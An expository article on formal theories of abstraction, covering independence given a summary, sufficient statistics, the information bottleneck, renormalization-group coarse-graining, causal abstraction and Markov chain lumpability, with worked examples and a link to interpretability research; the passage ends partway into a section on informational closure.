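# Formal notions of abstraction: independence given a summary, causal abstraction and natural latents

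## What it means for a coarse model to be right about a detailed one

Formal theories of abstraction are attempts to define mathematically when a coarse model of a system is correct, even though it leaves out most of what a detailed model contains. A gas is the usual example. A litre holds roughly 10²² molecules, and a detailed, low-level model gives each of them a position and a velocity. The coarse, high-level model has just a temperature, a pressure and a volume, and engineers get the right answers with it.

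A coarse model can be right without answering every question about the detailed one. The temperature and pressure of a gas help predict what a gauge on the container wall will read, or what happens to the pressure when someone lights a burner underneath, but not where a particular molecule will be in a minute. Statistical physics explains this success by deriving temperature and pressure from the statistics of very many particles. In other fields, such an explanation is often missing. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) observe in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that many coarse descriptions rest on aggregate or indirect measurements, with little theory relating them to the underlying details.

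### Probability and information

A random variable is a quantity that takes one of several values with certain probabilities, like the roll of a die. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of several variables. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a game in which someone rolls two dice and shows only their sum S and their difference D. The combination S = 2, D = 0 has probability 1/36, since only a pair of ones produces it. D = 0 has probability 1/6 if the sum is unknown, but is certain if the sum is 2, written P(D=0 | S=2) = 1.

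Two variables are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. A and B are conditionally independent given Z if this holds once Z is known, so that P(B | A, Z) = P(B | Z). Suppose that a gas is at 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees, each equally likely, and that two thermometers, A and B, measure it. Each shows the true temperature nine times out of ten, and they err independently. When a thermometer errs, it confuses 10 with 20, or 30 with 40. The two readings usually agree, so they are far from independent. But once we know that the gas is at 40 degrees, A's reading doesn't help predict B's, because B shows 40 with probability 0.9 whatever A shows.

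A coarser variable than temperature might record only whether the gas is hot (30 or 40) or cold. Someone who knows only that the gas is hot should give B a 0.5 probability of showing 40, and should raise that to 0.82 after seeing A show 40, so the coarse variable, unlike the temperature, does not make the readings independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists this among the ordinary ways for conditional independence to fail, since effects that are independent given their common cause can be dependent given only whether that cause is high or low.

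Information theory puts a size on such failures, in bits. The entropy of a variable,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, about 2.58. The mutual information of two variables,

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

is the average amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. In the dice game the sum has an entropy of 3.27 bits and so does the difference. Together they determine both dice, so the pair has log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, and the sum and the difference share about 1.38. Computing the mutual information separately for each value of a third variable Z, and then averaging, gives the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z). For the thermometers it is zero given the temperature and about 0.32 bits given only "hot" or "cold".

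The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same variable:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the expected extra log loss, in bits, from forecasting with Q when P is the true distribution. Suppose two dice add up to 2. A forecaster who knows the sum is certain that the difference is 0 (P), while one who ignores the sum gives that a probability of 1/6 (Q), so the divergence is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite, because the forecaster who is certain of 0 gives no probability to differences that the other considers possible. To compare a coarse model with a detailed one, let P be the forecast of Y from all the details and Q the forecast from a summary of them. If the divergence is zero whatever the details are, the discarded details are irrelevant to Y once the summary is known.

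### Causes and interventions

The ideas above describe what an onlooker should expect, but not what will happen after somebody acts. The standard tool for predicting that is the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has background variables, whose values are set outside the model and follow some joint distribution, and an equation for every other variable that computes it from its direct causes and the background variables. In the dice game, the background variables are the dice U₁ and U₂, and the equations are S = U₁ + U₂ and D = U₁ − U₂. A model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it.

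An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well done the meat is. With the gas knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low by outside means, such as kerosene and a match, while the knob is still on high, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because setting a variable affects only the variables downstream of it.

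Observing a variable gives information about its causes as well as its effects, so P(Y | x) and P(Y | do(x)) can differ. If we see that the dice add up to 2, we know that both are ones and their difference is 0. The intervention do(S = 2) amounts to announcing a sum of 2 regardless of the roll, so the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows why this can matter. X is a drug and Y is survival. A quarter of the patients have an unobserved resistance to the disease. In this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Treated patients survive if they are resistant and die otherwise. The drug looks excellent because 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of untreated patients, but the treated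 survival rate is high because 74 percent of those patients are resistant. If everybody received the drug, survival would fall to 25 percent, whereas 40 percent would survive if nobody did. Resistance is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of both the treatment and the outcome. It affects treatment through blood pressure.

More data on the drug and survival alone would not reveal the mistake. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, the observed probabilities do not determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions about the causes. Conditional independence only partly narrows down the causal structure. If X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, the graph may be X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z or X ← Y → Z, and all three imply the same independences. So a high-level model can reproduce every observed probability and still be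 wrong about the effects of interventions.

### Four questions about a summary

A summary map, or summary for short, is a function f that takes the detailed variables X and returns something coarser, f(X), so that many detailed states share one value. *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, an early list by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, includes sorting the voltages on a chip into high and low, as engineers do. Rubenstein and colleagues mention replacing the neurons of a brain region with the region's average activity, and the course of a chemical reaction with its final proportions. Any function of X counts as a summary, even a useless one, so a theory of abstraction needs a way to pick out the good ones. There are at least four criteria it might use.

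One possible test of a coarse model f(X) is whether it keeps all the information about X that matters far away, where "far away" means that any influence between X and the distant variable passes through other variables in between. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarising the information in some chunk of the world that is relevant at a distance. For example, a thermometer in the next room responds to the gas, but molecular collisions in the walls and the air have scrambled any trace of where individual molecules were. Formally, X and the distant variable are independent given f(X), so once f(X) is known, the details of X provide no more information about the distant variable.

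A summary can be adequate in that way and still not contain enough information to predict its own later values. A photograph of a ball in flight, taken with a fast enough shutter, depends only on the ball's position, but where the ball will be a second later also depends on its velocity. A model that kept only the position would need information from the detailed model at every step. A separate requirement is therefore that the current summary predict later summaries as well as the full details would. A gas near equilibrium in a closed container meets this requirement, because its current energy and volume are enough to predict its later temperature and pressure.

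Heating the gas, by contrast, changes the system. One can work out the result by altering the motions of all the molecules in the low-level model and then computing the temperature and pressure, or by making the corresponding change directly in the high-level model. The two levels are consistent under interventions if both methods give the same distribution for every intervention under consideration. Rubenstein and colleagues hold that a sentence like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the levels are consistent in this way.

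This agreement is not guaranteed, because many detailed states can share one summary. In an example from *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the exact times of all of the neurons' spikes determine whether a 30-hertz rhythm is present, but many different spike patterns produce that rhythm. An intervention that sets the rhythm therefore corresponds to many interventions on the spikes, and these may have different effects. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a case with four variables, in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂, and the summaries are the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ will find that the X average drives the Y average, while someone who can change only Y₂ will find the reverse. The paper concludes that even the direction of causation depends on which actions are available, and it doubts that the macro-variables of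 ordinary causal talk often satisfy any consistency condition, even a weak one. The gas does show agreement, because a burner and an electric coil that bring it to the same temperature in the same container leave it at the same pressure once it has settled. How far other systems resemble the gas is an empirical question. Agreement can also be partial, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) turns the consistency requirement into a measure of error.

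The complete list of positions and velocities keeps everything that matters far away, predicts itself as well as anything can, and agrees with itself under every intervention, but it is not an abstraction. Many summaries between that list and the familiar temperature and pressure may also work, so it is unclear whether another modeller, perhaps with a very different mind, would have to arrive at the same one. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that most human concepts are summaries of what is relevant far away, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. He and David Lorell developed natural latents in an attempt to state conditions under which one can prove such convergence.

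### Who has asked, and what interpretability researchers want

Statisticians faced the problem of what to keep when they studied sufficient statistics. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias a hundred times, the number of heads contains everything the flips reveal about the bias, so their order can be ignored. Physicists faced the problem of finding self-contained coarse laws when they tried to derive the equations of fluid flow from the motion of molecules.

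The question about interventions belongs mainly to causal modelling, where Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition of agreement in 2017 and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added a series of stricter ones in 2019. In the strictest of these, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigm of the whole subject and as especially useful for AI models. Wentworth's work, most of it from 2020 onwards, began instead as groundwork for a theory of agents that are part of the world they model and need models at several levels of detail.

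Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what goes on inside trained neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that in an obvious sense all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, since anyone can read its weights and activation functions. To understand the network, researchers also want a short algorithm that a human can follow and that is a true account of how the network works. An algorithm can match the network's outputs without being a true account of it. For example, a network might add numbers correctly on every test but contain nothing that corresponds to carrying a digit, in which case the schoolbook algorithm would be a "just-so" story about it.

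Ruling out such stories requires intervening on the inside of the network and checking that the algorithm predicts the result. Geiger and colleagues stress that interpretability has an advantage here over the sciences of weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and set every low-level variable of a network exactly. Their theory is built for that setting. It leaves out probability because the networks are deterministic, so conditional independence plays no direct role in it. It must also account for concepts that spread over overlapping groups of neurons, where it is far from obvious which low-level variables a summary should cover.

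## Independence given a summary

Wentworth arrived at his criterion in 2020 by narrowing a much looser one. A high-level model discards information but can still be used to answer some questions correctly, so the looser criterion starts from a set of queries Q, which are events and statements whose probabilities somebody wants to know. Given a low-level model M, the high-level model keeps the probabilities P(Q | M) and discards everything else. For example, a street map made from a database of photographs of every street in New York leaves out the shop fronts and potholes, but it can still be used to check whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Metropolitan Museum.

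As Wentworth himself pointed out, any function of any data satisfies this definition, because nothing restricts the queries Q. For example, the string made of every ninth letter in an encyclopaedia is gibberish, but it is a perfect high-level model of the encyclopaedia if the queries are "what is the ninth letter?", "what is the eighteenth?" and so on.

His next step was to fix the queries before anyone proposes a summary. Let X be the variables to summarise, Z the variables near X, and Y all the remaining variables, so that any interaction between X and Y passes through Z. A summary f is good if

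P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat other stars as points with a mass, a momentum and a position. Sometimes the summary can be empty. For example, a Markov chain Monte Carlo program draws each random sample by modifying the last one, but samples far enough apart in the run are nearly independent.

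Y has to stand for all the distant variables jointly. Suppose X is a single bit, one distant machine holds a random one-bit key, and another holds X encrypted with that key (the two bits added, with 1 + 1 counting as 0). Neither machine alone reveals anything about X, so X is independent of each one given an empty summary. But the two machines together determine X, so X is independent of the pair only if the summary is X itself.

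Wentworth handles the nearby variables, on the other hand, by averaging over them. He does this in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, an earlier statement of the criterion, to settle whether a summary should keep information that matters only for certain values of other variables, as when a conditional in a program returns one of two variables. Someone planning the Los Angeles end of a drive from San Francisco, for example, can average over the details of the route through the Bay Area, and needs only the choice of highway and a rough arrival time. Wentworth usually attributes the loss of detail to noise in Z, but noise isn't required. An opaque brick wall also satisfies the equation, because it hides what is behind it.

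### The smallest adequate summary

Since the complete details always satisfy the equation, an abstraction should be the smallest summary that does, and here statistics already has the answer. A summary that satisfies the equation is a sufficient statistic of X for Y. Because f(X) is a function of X, the information that X has about Y splits into two parts,

I(X;Y) = I(f(X);Y) + I(X;Y | f(X)),

and f is sufficient exactly when the last term is zero. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) accordingly defines sufficiency as I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y), and a minimal sufficient statistic as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

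Grouping the detailed states x that have the same forecast P(Y | X = x), and keeping only the group, gives a minimal sufficient summary. It is sufficient because someone who knows only the group should average the forecasts of its states, and since these are all equal, the average is the forecast for each state. It is also minimal. If g is any other sufficient summary, then P(Y | x) = P(Y | g(x)), so two states with the same value of g have the same forecast and belong to the same group. Therefore g(x) determines the group, and g cannot have lower entropy than the grouping.

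The forecast P(Y | X) labels the group of X values that produce it, so it is a minimal sufficient statistic. Someone who has computed P(Y | X) from a large data file can lose the file without losing any information needed to predict Y. Other labels work equally well if they correspond one to one with the forecasts, and they are usually more convenient. For example, a temperature is easier to use than the list of probabilities it implies for every distant gauge.

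The same construction appears in the study of time series, where *Computational Mechanics* takes X to be the past of a process and Y its future. It groups pasts that give the same forecast and proves that these groups, called "causal states", are minimal sufficient statistics.

### Many chunks at once

So far the criterion covers one chunk of the world and its surroundings. Wentworth's third step applies it to a whole system. Divide the low-level variables into chunks X₁, …, Xₙ, and give each chunk a summary Hᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) and a set Zᵢ of nearby variables. Two chunks are far apart if neither overlaps the other or the other's nearby set. For every selection S of chunks that are all far apart from each other, the system form requires

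P(X_S, H_S) = P(H_S) ∏ P(Xᵢ | Hᵢ),

with the product running over the chunks in S. The summaries may depend on each other in any way at all, but the details of each chunk depend only on its own summary. To simulate widely separated parts of a chip, for example, one could draw all their digital values together, and then fill in the exact voltages of each part without looking at the others.

This follows from the condition on single chunks. Wentworth proves it by adding chunks one at a time, using a lemma that lets a chunk and its summary replace each other in conditional probabilities, but there is a shorter route. Take n chunks that are all far apart. From the point of view of chunk i, all the others are distant variables, so Xᵢ is independent of them given Hᵢ. The chain rule of probability expands any joint distribution one variable at a time:

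P(X₁, …, Xₙ | H₁, …, Hₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | H₁, …, Hₙ, X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁).

In the factor for chunk i, everything to the right of the bar except Hᵢ is either another chunk or a function of another chunk. Independence lets us delete all of it, leaving P(Xᵢ | Hᵢ). Multiplying these factors by the probability of the summaries gives the system form.

For the converse, split the far-apart chunks into two sets, S and T. Write out the system form for both sets together and divide it by the system form for S alone. Since the chunks determine their summaries, the result is

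P(X_T | X_S) = P(H_T | H_S) ∏ P(Xᵢ | Hᵢ),

where the product now runs over T. The details of the chunks in S have cancelled, and only their summaries remain. So P(X_T | X_S) = P(X_T | H_S), which is the original criterion.

The equivalence requires all chunks in S and T to be far apart. Wentworth states the original condition more broadly, for any S that is far from T, even if S contains neighbours, and that version can be stronger than the product formula. Suppose two adjacent wires feed a gate whose output is 1 when they differ, and the output travels across the chip. If each wire carries a fair random bit, then either wire alone, averaged over the other, gives no information about the output, so its smallest summary is empty, even though the two wires together determine the output. Because the wires are neighbours, the product formula never includes both at once, so it doesn't detect that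 the two empty summaries omit this information. Treating the pair as a single chunk solves this, because its summary then records whether the two bits are the same or different.

### A signal with private noise

The criterion is easy to check by hand in a small example. Chunk A consists of a signal bit a and a private bit r, and chunk B consists of a signal bit b and a private bit s. The bits a, r and s are independent fair coins, and b is a copy of a, flipped with probability 0.1.

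Of the sixteen joint states, the eight in which the signals agree have probability 0.1125 each, and the other eight have probability 0.0125 each. The signals are the natural candidates for summaries, so H₁ = a and H₂ = b. Each agreeing pair of signals has probability 0.45, and each private bit contributes a factor of ½, so the product formula gives 0.45 × ½ × ½ = 0.1125. Each disagreeing pair has probability 0.05, so the formula gives 0.05 × ½ × ½ = 0.0125. Both results match the joint probabilities, so the signals satisfy the criterion.

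The two chunks share 0.531 bits: b has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.469 remain once a is known. The signals carry all of this. Other summaries of A do worse, or take up more room than they need:

| Summary of chunk A | Entropy (bits) | Information about B (bits) | Information missed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| private bit r | 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| whether a and r are both 1 | 0.811 | 0.172 | 0.359 |
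| signal a | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| both bits | 2 | 0.531 | 0 |

The signal is also minimal, because chunk A's four states produce only two different forecasts of B, one for each value of a. The signals are still strongly dependent, which the criterion allows.

### When a summary may lose a little

The exact criterion is sensitive to tiny differences in probability. If the flip probability in the example were 0.1 when r = 0 and 0.1001 when r = 1, all four states of A would give different forecasts, and the minimal sufficient statistic would double in size to capture information with almost no practical value. Grouping states by their forecasts gives a minimal sufficient statistic for any discrete distribution, so *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* is too strong in claiming that exact ones exist only for very special distributions, the exponential families. But outside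 such special cases, there are often about as many groups as states, so the statistic compresses little or nothing.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced the all-or-nothing requirement with a trade. Their starting point was lossy compression, where an engineer normally has to supply a distortion function that says how bad each error is. For speech nobody knows the right one. Often, though, a second variable indicates what is relevant, such as a transcript if the aim is to recognise words, or the speaker's name if the aim is to recognise voices. So they look for a code T for X, possibly a random one, that minimises

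I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the size of the code and the second its information about Y, with β setting the price of that information. At β = 0 the best code keeps nothing, and as β grows it keeps more and more detail. The best code satisfies

P(t | x) ∝ P(t) exp(−β KL[P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | t)]),

so it tends to give the same codeword to states with similar forecasts. Tishby and colleagues stress that they never assumed the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a measure of error. It emerges from the minimisation.

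In the two-chunk example, with X = A and Y = B, the optimal code does not depend on the private bit r, because r makes no difference to the forecast of B. For β below about 1.56, it does not depend on the signal a either. Just above that value it keeps a very noisy copy of a, which becomes more accurate as β increases. At β = 2 the copy flips a about 5 percent of the time, so the code carries 0.70 bits about A instead of 1 and keeps 0.41 of the 0.53 bits about B. The code approaches the exact summary as β grows but does not reach it at any finite β, because the divergences in the formula are all finite here and so every codeword retains some probability.

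*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) cites a theorem showing that, when X is discrete, the minimal sufficient statistics of X for Y are the functions of X with the least information about X among those with the most information about Y. When X is continuous, every minimal sufficient statistic still meets this condition, but a function that meets it need not be a minimal sufficient statistic. A smooth function of a continuous variable typically carries infinite information about it, so information can't be used to compare how much of X such functions retain.

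### Blocks, buffers and surroundings in physics

Physicists face a version of this problem in the renormalization group, a family of methods for relating descriptions of a system at different scales. They repeatedly replace blocks of a material with a few coarse variables and study how the description changes, but the methods don't determine which variables to use. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, choose them for the information they carry about a block's distant surroundings. They take a small area V, skip a buffer around it, and call the rest the environment E. They then train a neural network to find a small set of variables H, computed from V, that maximises the mutual information I(H;E). The buffer plays the role of Wentworth's Z.

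Koch-Janusz and Ringel first tried the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and interact with their neighbours. For a block of four spins and one coarse variable, the network learned to weight the four equally, so that their average determines the coarse variable, which is the block spin physicists have long used. They also tried a harder case, the dimer model, whose states are ways of covering a grid with links so that each point belongs to exactly one link. The right coarse variables resemble the components of an electric field and look nothing like links. Theorists had found these variables through a chain of mathematical mappings, but the network found them from samples alone. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel added pairs of tightly coupled spins that had no connection to anything else, the network gave them zero weight, despite their conspicuous pattern.

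They also trained a standard network to reproduce the distribution of states in the dimer model as accurately as possible, and it learned quite different features. So a good compressed description of a block can be a bad summary of the block's information about distant places. Repeated coarse-graining of the Ising model located its critical temperature to within 1 percent and gave 1.0 ± 0.15 for an exponent whose exact value is 1. However, the method fixes the number of coarse variables in advance and finds the best set of that size. It does not check that I(H;E) reaches I(V;E), so the result can fall short of Wentworth's equation by an unknown amount. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that more recent versions limit I(H;V) instead of the number of variables. This brings them very close to the information bottleneck.

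*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical explanation. It applies the information bottleneck to a system with short-range interactions on a long cylinder, divided along its length into a block, a buffer and an environment. When the buffer is thick, the optimal code depends on the block only through the quantity that the renormalization group independently ranks as most relevant to large-scale behaviour. For the Ising model at its critical point, this is the magnetisation. The code stays empty until β reaches a threshold of about 1/ε², where ε is the factor by which the longest-lived correlation shrinks across the buffer. The two-chunk example follows the same rule, with a correlation of 0.8 between its signals and a threshold of 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56. Numerical solutions for an Ising cylinder with a circumference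 of three sites agreed closely with the prediction.

The optimal code in this result is still an approximation. Less relevant quantities also reach the environment, but their contribution shrinks exponentially faster as the buffer thickens. An exact sufficient statistic would have to keep every such quantity that affects the forecast at all. Gordon and colleagues thus explain how a very small summary can be almost adequate in systems where the exact criterion permits hardly any compression. Wentworth similarly claims that, in the world in general, one can usually choose chunks whose summaries have few dimensions. His slides for the Topos Institute illustrate this with a covariance calculation in which the successive independent components have strengths of 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. The criterion does not guarantee such a steep fall, and covariance detects only linear relationships.

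Exact versions exist for some systems. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (Chen, 2026) studies coarse-graining steps that leave a region's mutual information with everything outside it unchanged. This condition is stricter than Wentworth's because it allows no buffer. A step meets it exactly when an operation on the coarse-grained region alone can restore the original joint state of the region and its surroundings. The operation need not recover the details that were lost. In the two-chunk example, someone who has kept a and lost r can toss a new coin for r. The new bit will often be wrong, but the joint distribution of A and B will be the same as before.

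### Programs, where nothing lies between

Programmers use the word "abstraction" for something with a more clearly defined boundary. Code that calls a sorting function depends on the input and output lists, not on the order in which the function swaps items. No noisy intermediate variables or distance separate the function from the code that calls it, so Wentworth treats this as the special case in which Z is empty. X contains the function's internal variables, Y is everything outside the function, and f(X) consists of its inputs and outputs.

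The equation holds in that case, but it captures much less than a programmer wants to know. Suppose a program only ever sorts the numbers 1, 2 and 3, in various orders, and never uses the original order for anything else. The output is always 1, 2, 3, so it gives the rest of the program no information, and the smallest summary of the function is empty. A function that ignores its input and returns 1, 2, 3 would have the same summary. The two functions behave differently only when given a list with different contents. In a deterministic program with a fixed input, every variable is constant, so all of the independences hold trivially. Wentworth accepts that the analysis relies mostly on interventions in such cases, and he also gave an interventional version of the criterion.

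The digital value of a memory cell is not always a complete summary of its charge. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gave the example of row hammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks and bits flip in adjacent rows. This can affect even software that has no connection with the attacking program. Such access patterns are so rare in ordinary use that the conditional mutual information, which is an average, would be close to zero, but an attacker makes them common. A summary can therefore pass a test on typical data and fail badly when someone can choose the data.

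### Who decides what is far away

Anyone applying the criterion must first choose which variables count as near each other, and this choice can change the summary. The worked example could have a third chunk that holds a copy of A's private bit r. The smallest summary of A is still the signal if that chunk counts as near A, but it must also include r if the chunk counts as far away. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* leaves the choice to the application, and suggests using positions in space and time or the structure of a graph.

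If we could freely choose what counts as near, the old problem would return. We could declare everything near the encyclopaedia except a notebook containing every ninth letter of its text, and those letters would again be the ideal summary. The criterion has content only if nearness is defined independently and in the same way for every chunk. The information bottleneck has the same problem, and Tishby and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of Y determines what is relevant.

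In episode 15 of AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked Wentworth what "far away" means. Wentworth answered by taking the causal graph of the world and surrounding a chunk of it with nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that all interaction between the two goes through it. Variables beyond many successive blankets are far from the chunk. Filan observed that this doesn't measure distance, since the blankets can be packed tightly or loosely. Wentworth agreed, and wanted only to define what it means to get further and further away.

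Filan also described a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replied that blankets drawn along different directions can give different abstractions, because different information survives along each. Alternatively, one can do without blankets and look for the region that shares a particular piece of information, such as the cone of air that carries the programme. If Y stands for everything outside the neighbourhood, as in the original equation, the summary of the house has to contain both the programme and the heart rates, although someone standing in one of the beams needs only the information that beam carries.

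The causal graph is a reasonable way to define nearness, though it presupposes that someone has already divided the world into variables. In physics, the interactions help more in defining it. Chen notes that in any classical system in thermal equilibrium with local interactions, whatever lies between two distant regions accounts for all of the correlation between them, even at a critical point. This can fail away from equilibrium. For the short-range systems that Gordon and colleagues analyse, the exact width of the buffer matters little once it is large. Widening it further weakens the leading feature and raises the value of the trade-off parameter at which the bottleneck starts to keep it, but doesn't change which feature it is.

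## Coarse models that predict themselves

The least one can ask of a high-level model is that it give every event the same probability as the low-level model does. Belle (2020), in *Abstracting Probabilistic Models*, works this out for models that consist of logical sentences with probabilities attached. A refinement mapping m translates each basic high-level statement into a low-level formula and leaves "and" and "not" as they are, so every high-level statement φ has a low-level counterpart m(φ). The high-level model is a weak exact abstraction if

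P_high(φ) = P_low(m(φ))

for every φ in its vocabulary.

Belle's main example is a university where a course is easy with probability 0.7, medium with probability 0.1 and hard with probability 0.2. A certain kind of student is equally likely to get a 7, 8, 9 or 10 in an easy course, and equally likely to get a 5, 6, 7 or 8 in any other. The high-level model merges medium and hard into "not easy", with probability 0.3, and groups the grades into bad (5 or 6), OK (7 or 8) and good (9 or 10). It gives these students even chances of OK and good in an easy course, and of bad and OK in the others, and all its probabilities match those of the original model.

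The two models' probabilities have to match for combinations of statements, as well as for single statements. Belle claims that it is enough to check each basic statement and its negation, as long as the basic statements' translations have no low-level statements in common, but the proof multiplies probabilities as if the basic statements were independent. Suppose two fair coins are glued together so that they always land the same way up, and a high-level model treats them as separate. Each coin lands heads with probability ½ in both models, but the probability of two heads is ½ in the low-level model and ¼ in the high-level one.

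A stricter version in the same paper also requires the two models to agree on what is possible. Suppose computer science courses must include programming and physics courses must include fieldwork. A high-level model merges the two subjects into "science" and requires every science course to include both programming and fieldwork. If all existing courses happen to include both, the two models' probabilities can match exactly. But the high-level model doesn't allow a programming course without fieldwork, so it fails as soon as someone adds one and re-estimates the probabilities.

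### Why matching probabilities is not enough

Any summary map f can meet the basic demand. We only need to define the high-level probability of each value h as

Q(h) = Σ P(x), summed over all x with f(x) = h.

Every high-level event then has the right probability by construction. Mathematicians call Q the pushforward of P, and Belle notes in a footnote that the high-level distribution of an exact abstraction is essentially a pushforward. Even a poor summary, such as every ninth letter of an encyclopaedia, has one. Requiring these probabilities to match can therefore reveal errors in a high-level model that someone wrote separately, but it doesn't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

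Suppose we change the university example so that medium courses always lead to a 7 or 8 and hard courses to a 5 or 6. The merged model is still exact, and it gives a 2/3 probability of a bad grade in a course that isn't easy. This is correct on average but no use to a student in a medium course, who will certainly do OK.

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask which physical systems compute. If any mapping from physical states to symbols counts, a rock computes anything. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) blocks this conclusion by using time as the extra structure. It requires the mapping to preserve transitions, so that physical states with the same symbol lead to states with the same next symbol. More generally, a high-level model is closed if its variables predict each other as well as the low-level variables predict them.

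### Merging the states of a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose we sort the states into blocks and record only the block. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell studied when the sequence of blocks is itself a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. The condition, strong lumpability, is that all states in a block J have the same total probability of moving into any given block K:

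Σ P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x′) for all x and x′ in J, summing over y in K.

Suppose a chain has states a, b and c, and we merge b and c into a block M. We only need to check whether b and c go to a with the same probability. If both go there with probability 0.3, M goes to a with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.7, regardless of how the chain moves between b and c.

Now suppose b moves to a with probability 0.3 and c moves to a with probability 0.5. A chain that starts in b looks the same at the high level as one that starts in c, but their probabilities of moving to a differ. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that, with such a difference, no single coarse rule can be right for every starting state.

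Suppose that b and c otherwise stay where they are, and that a always moves to b or c with equal probability. A chain that has just entered M leaves on the next step with probability 0.4. If it stays, it is more likely to be in b, because chains leave more often from c. The probability of leaving on the following step is therefore lower, at 0.383. It falls to 0.368 after another step in M and approaches 0.3 as the stay lengthens. Because this probability depends on how long the chain has been in M, the merged chain has a memory that the original chain lacks.

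The practical effect is small in this case. In the long run the chain leaves M on 37.5 percent of the steps it spends there, and a modeller who used that one figure would predict only about 0.02 bits per step worse than someone who could see the exact state. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* lists the usual remedies, which are to keep more detail, let the forecast depend on history, or accept an approximation. Modellers often need one of these because most ways of merging the states of a Markov chain destroy the Markov property, as Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) note in *Software in the natural world*.

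### Letting the forecast depend on history

James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and others developed computational mechanics, which groups a process's possible pasts by the forecast they give. These groups are called causal states, and together with the transition probabilities between them they make up the process's ε-machine. The sequence of causal states is always a Markov chain, even when the observed sequence isn't.

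An example from Rosas and colleagues has four states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. The summary is "low" for 1 and 2 and "high" for 3 and 4, so an observer sees low, low, high, high, and so on. The chain is not lumpable under this summary, since "low" may be followed by either value. But the last two observations determine the next one, so seeing the exact state would not improve an observer's prediction of the summary. There are four causal states, one for each possible pair of observations.

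In the chain with 0.3 and 0.5, however, the probability of leaving M depends on how long the chain has been there, so every length of stay is a separate causal state. The merged sequence has infinitely many causal states, whereas the original chain has three, so discarding information has made the best predictor larger. Merging pasts with the same forecast never does this, because it keeps all of the predictive information while the memory shrinks or stays the same. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures a predictor's efficiency as predictive information per bit of stored memory, so this merging never lowers efficiency.

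### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to define what it would mean for a natural system to run software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. They look for high-level processes that are independent of their details in the same way. Let X be a detailed process and let Z = f(X) be its summary at each moment. Z is informationally closed if

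I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z),

so that the detailed history doesn't improve on the coarse history as a guide to the coarse future.

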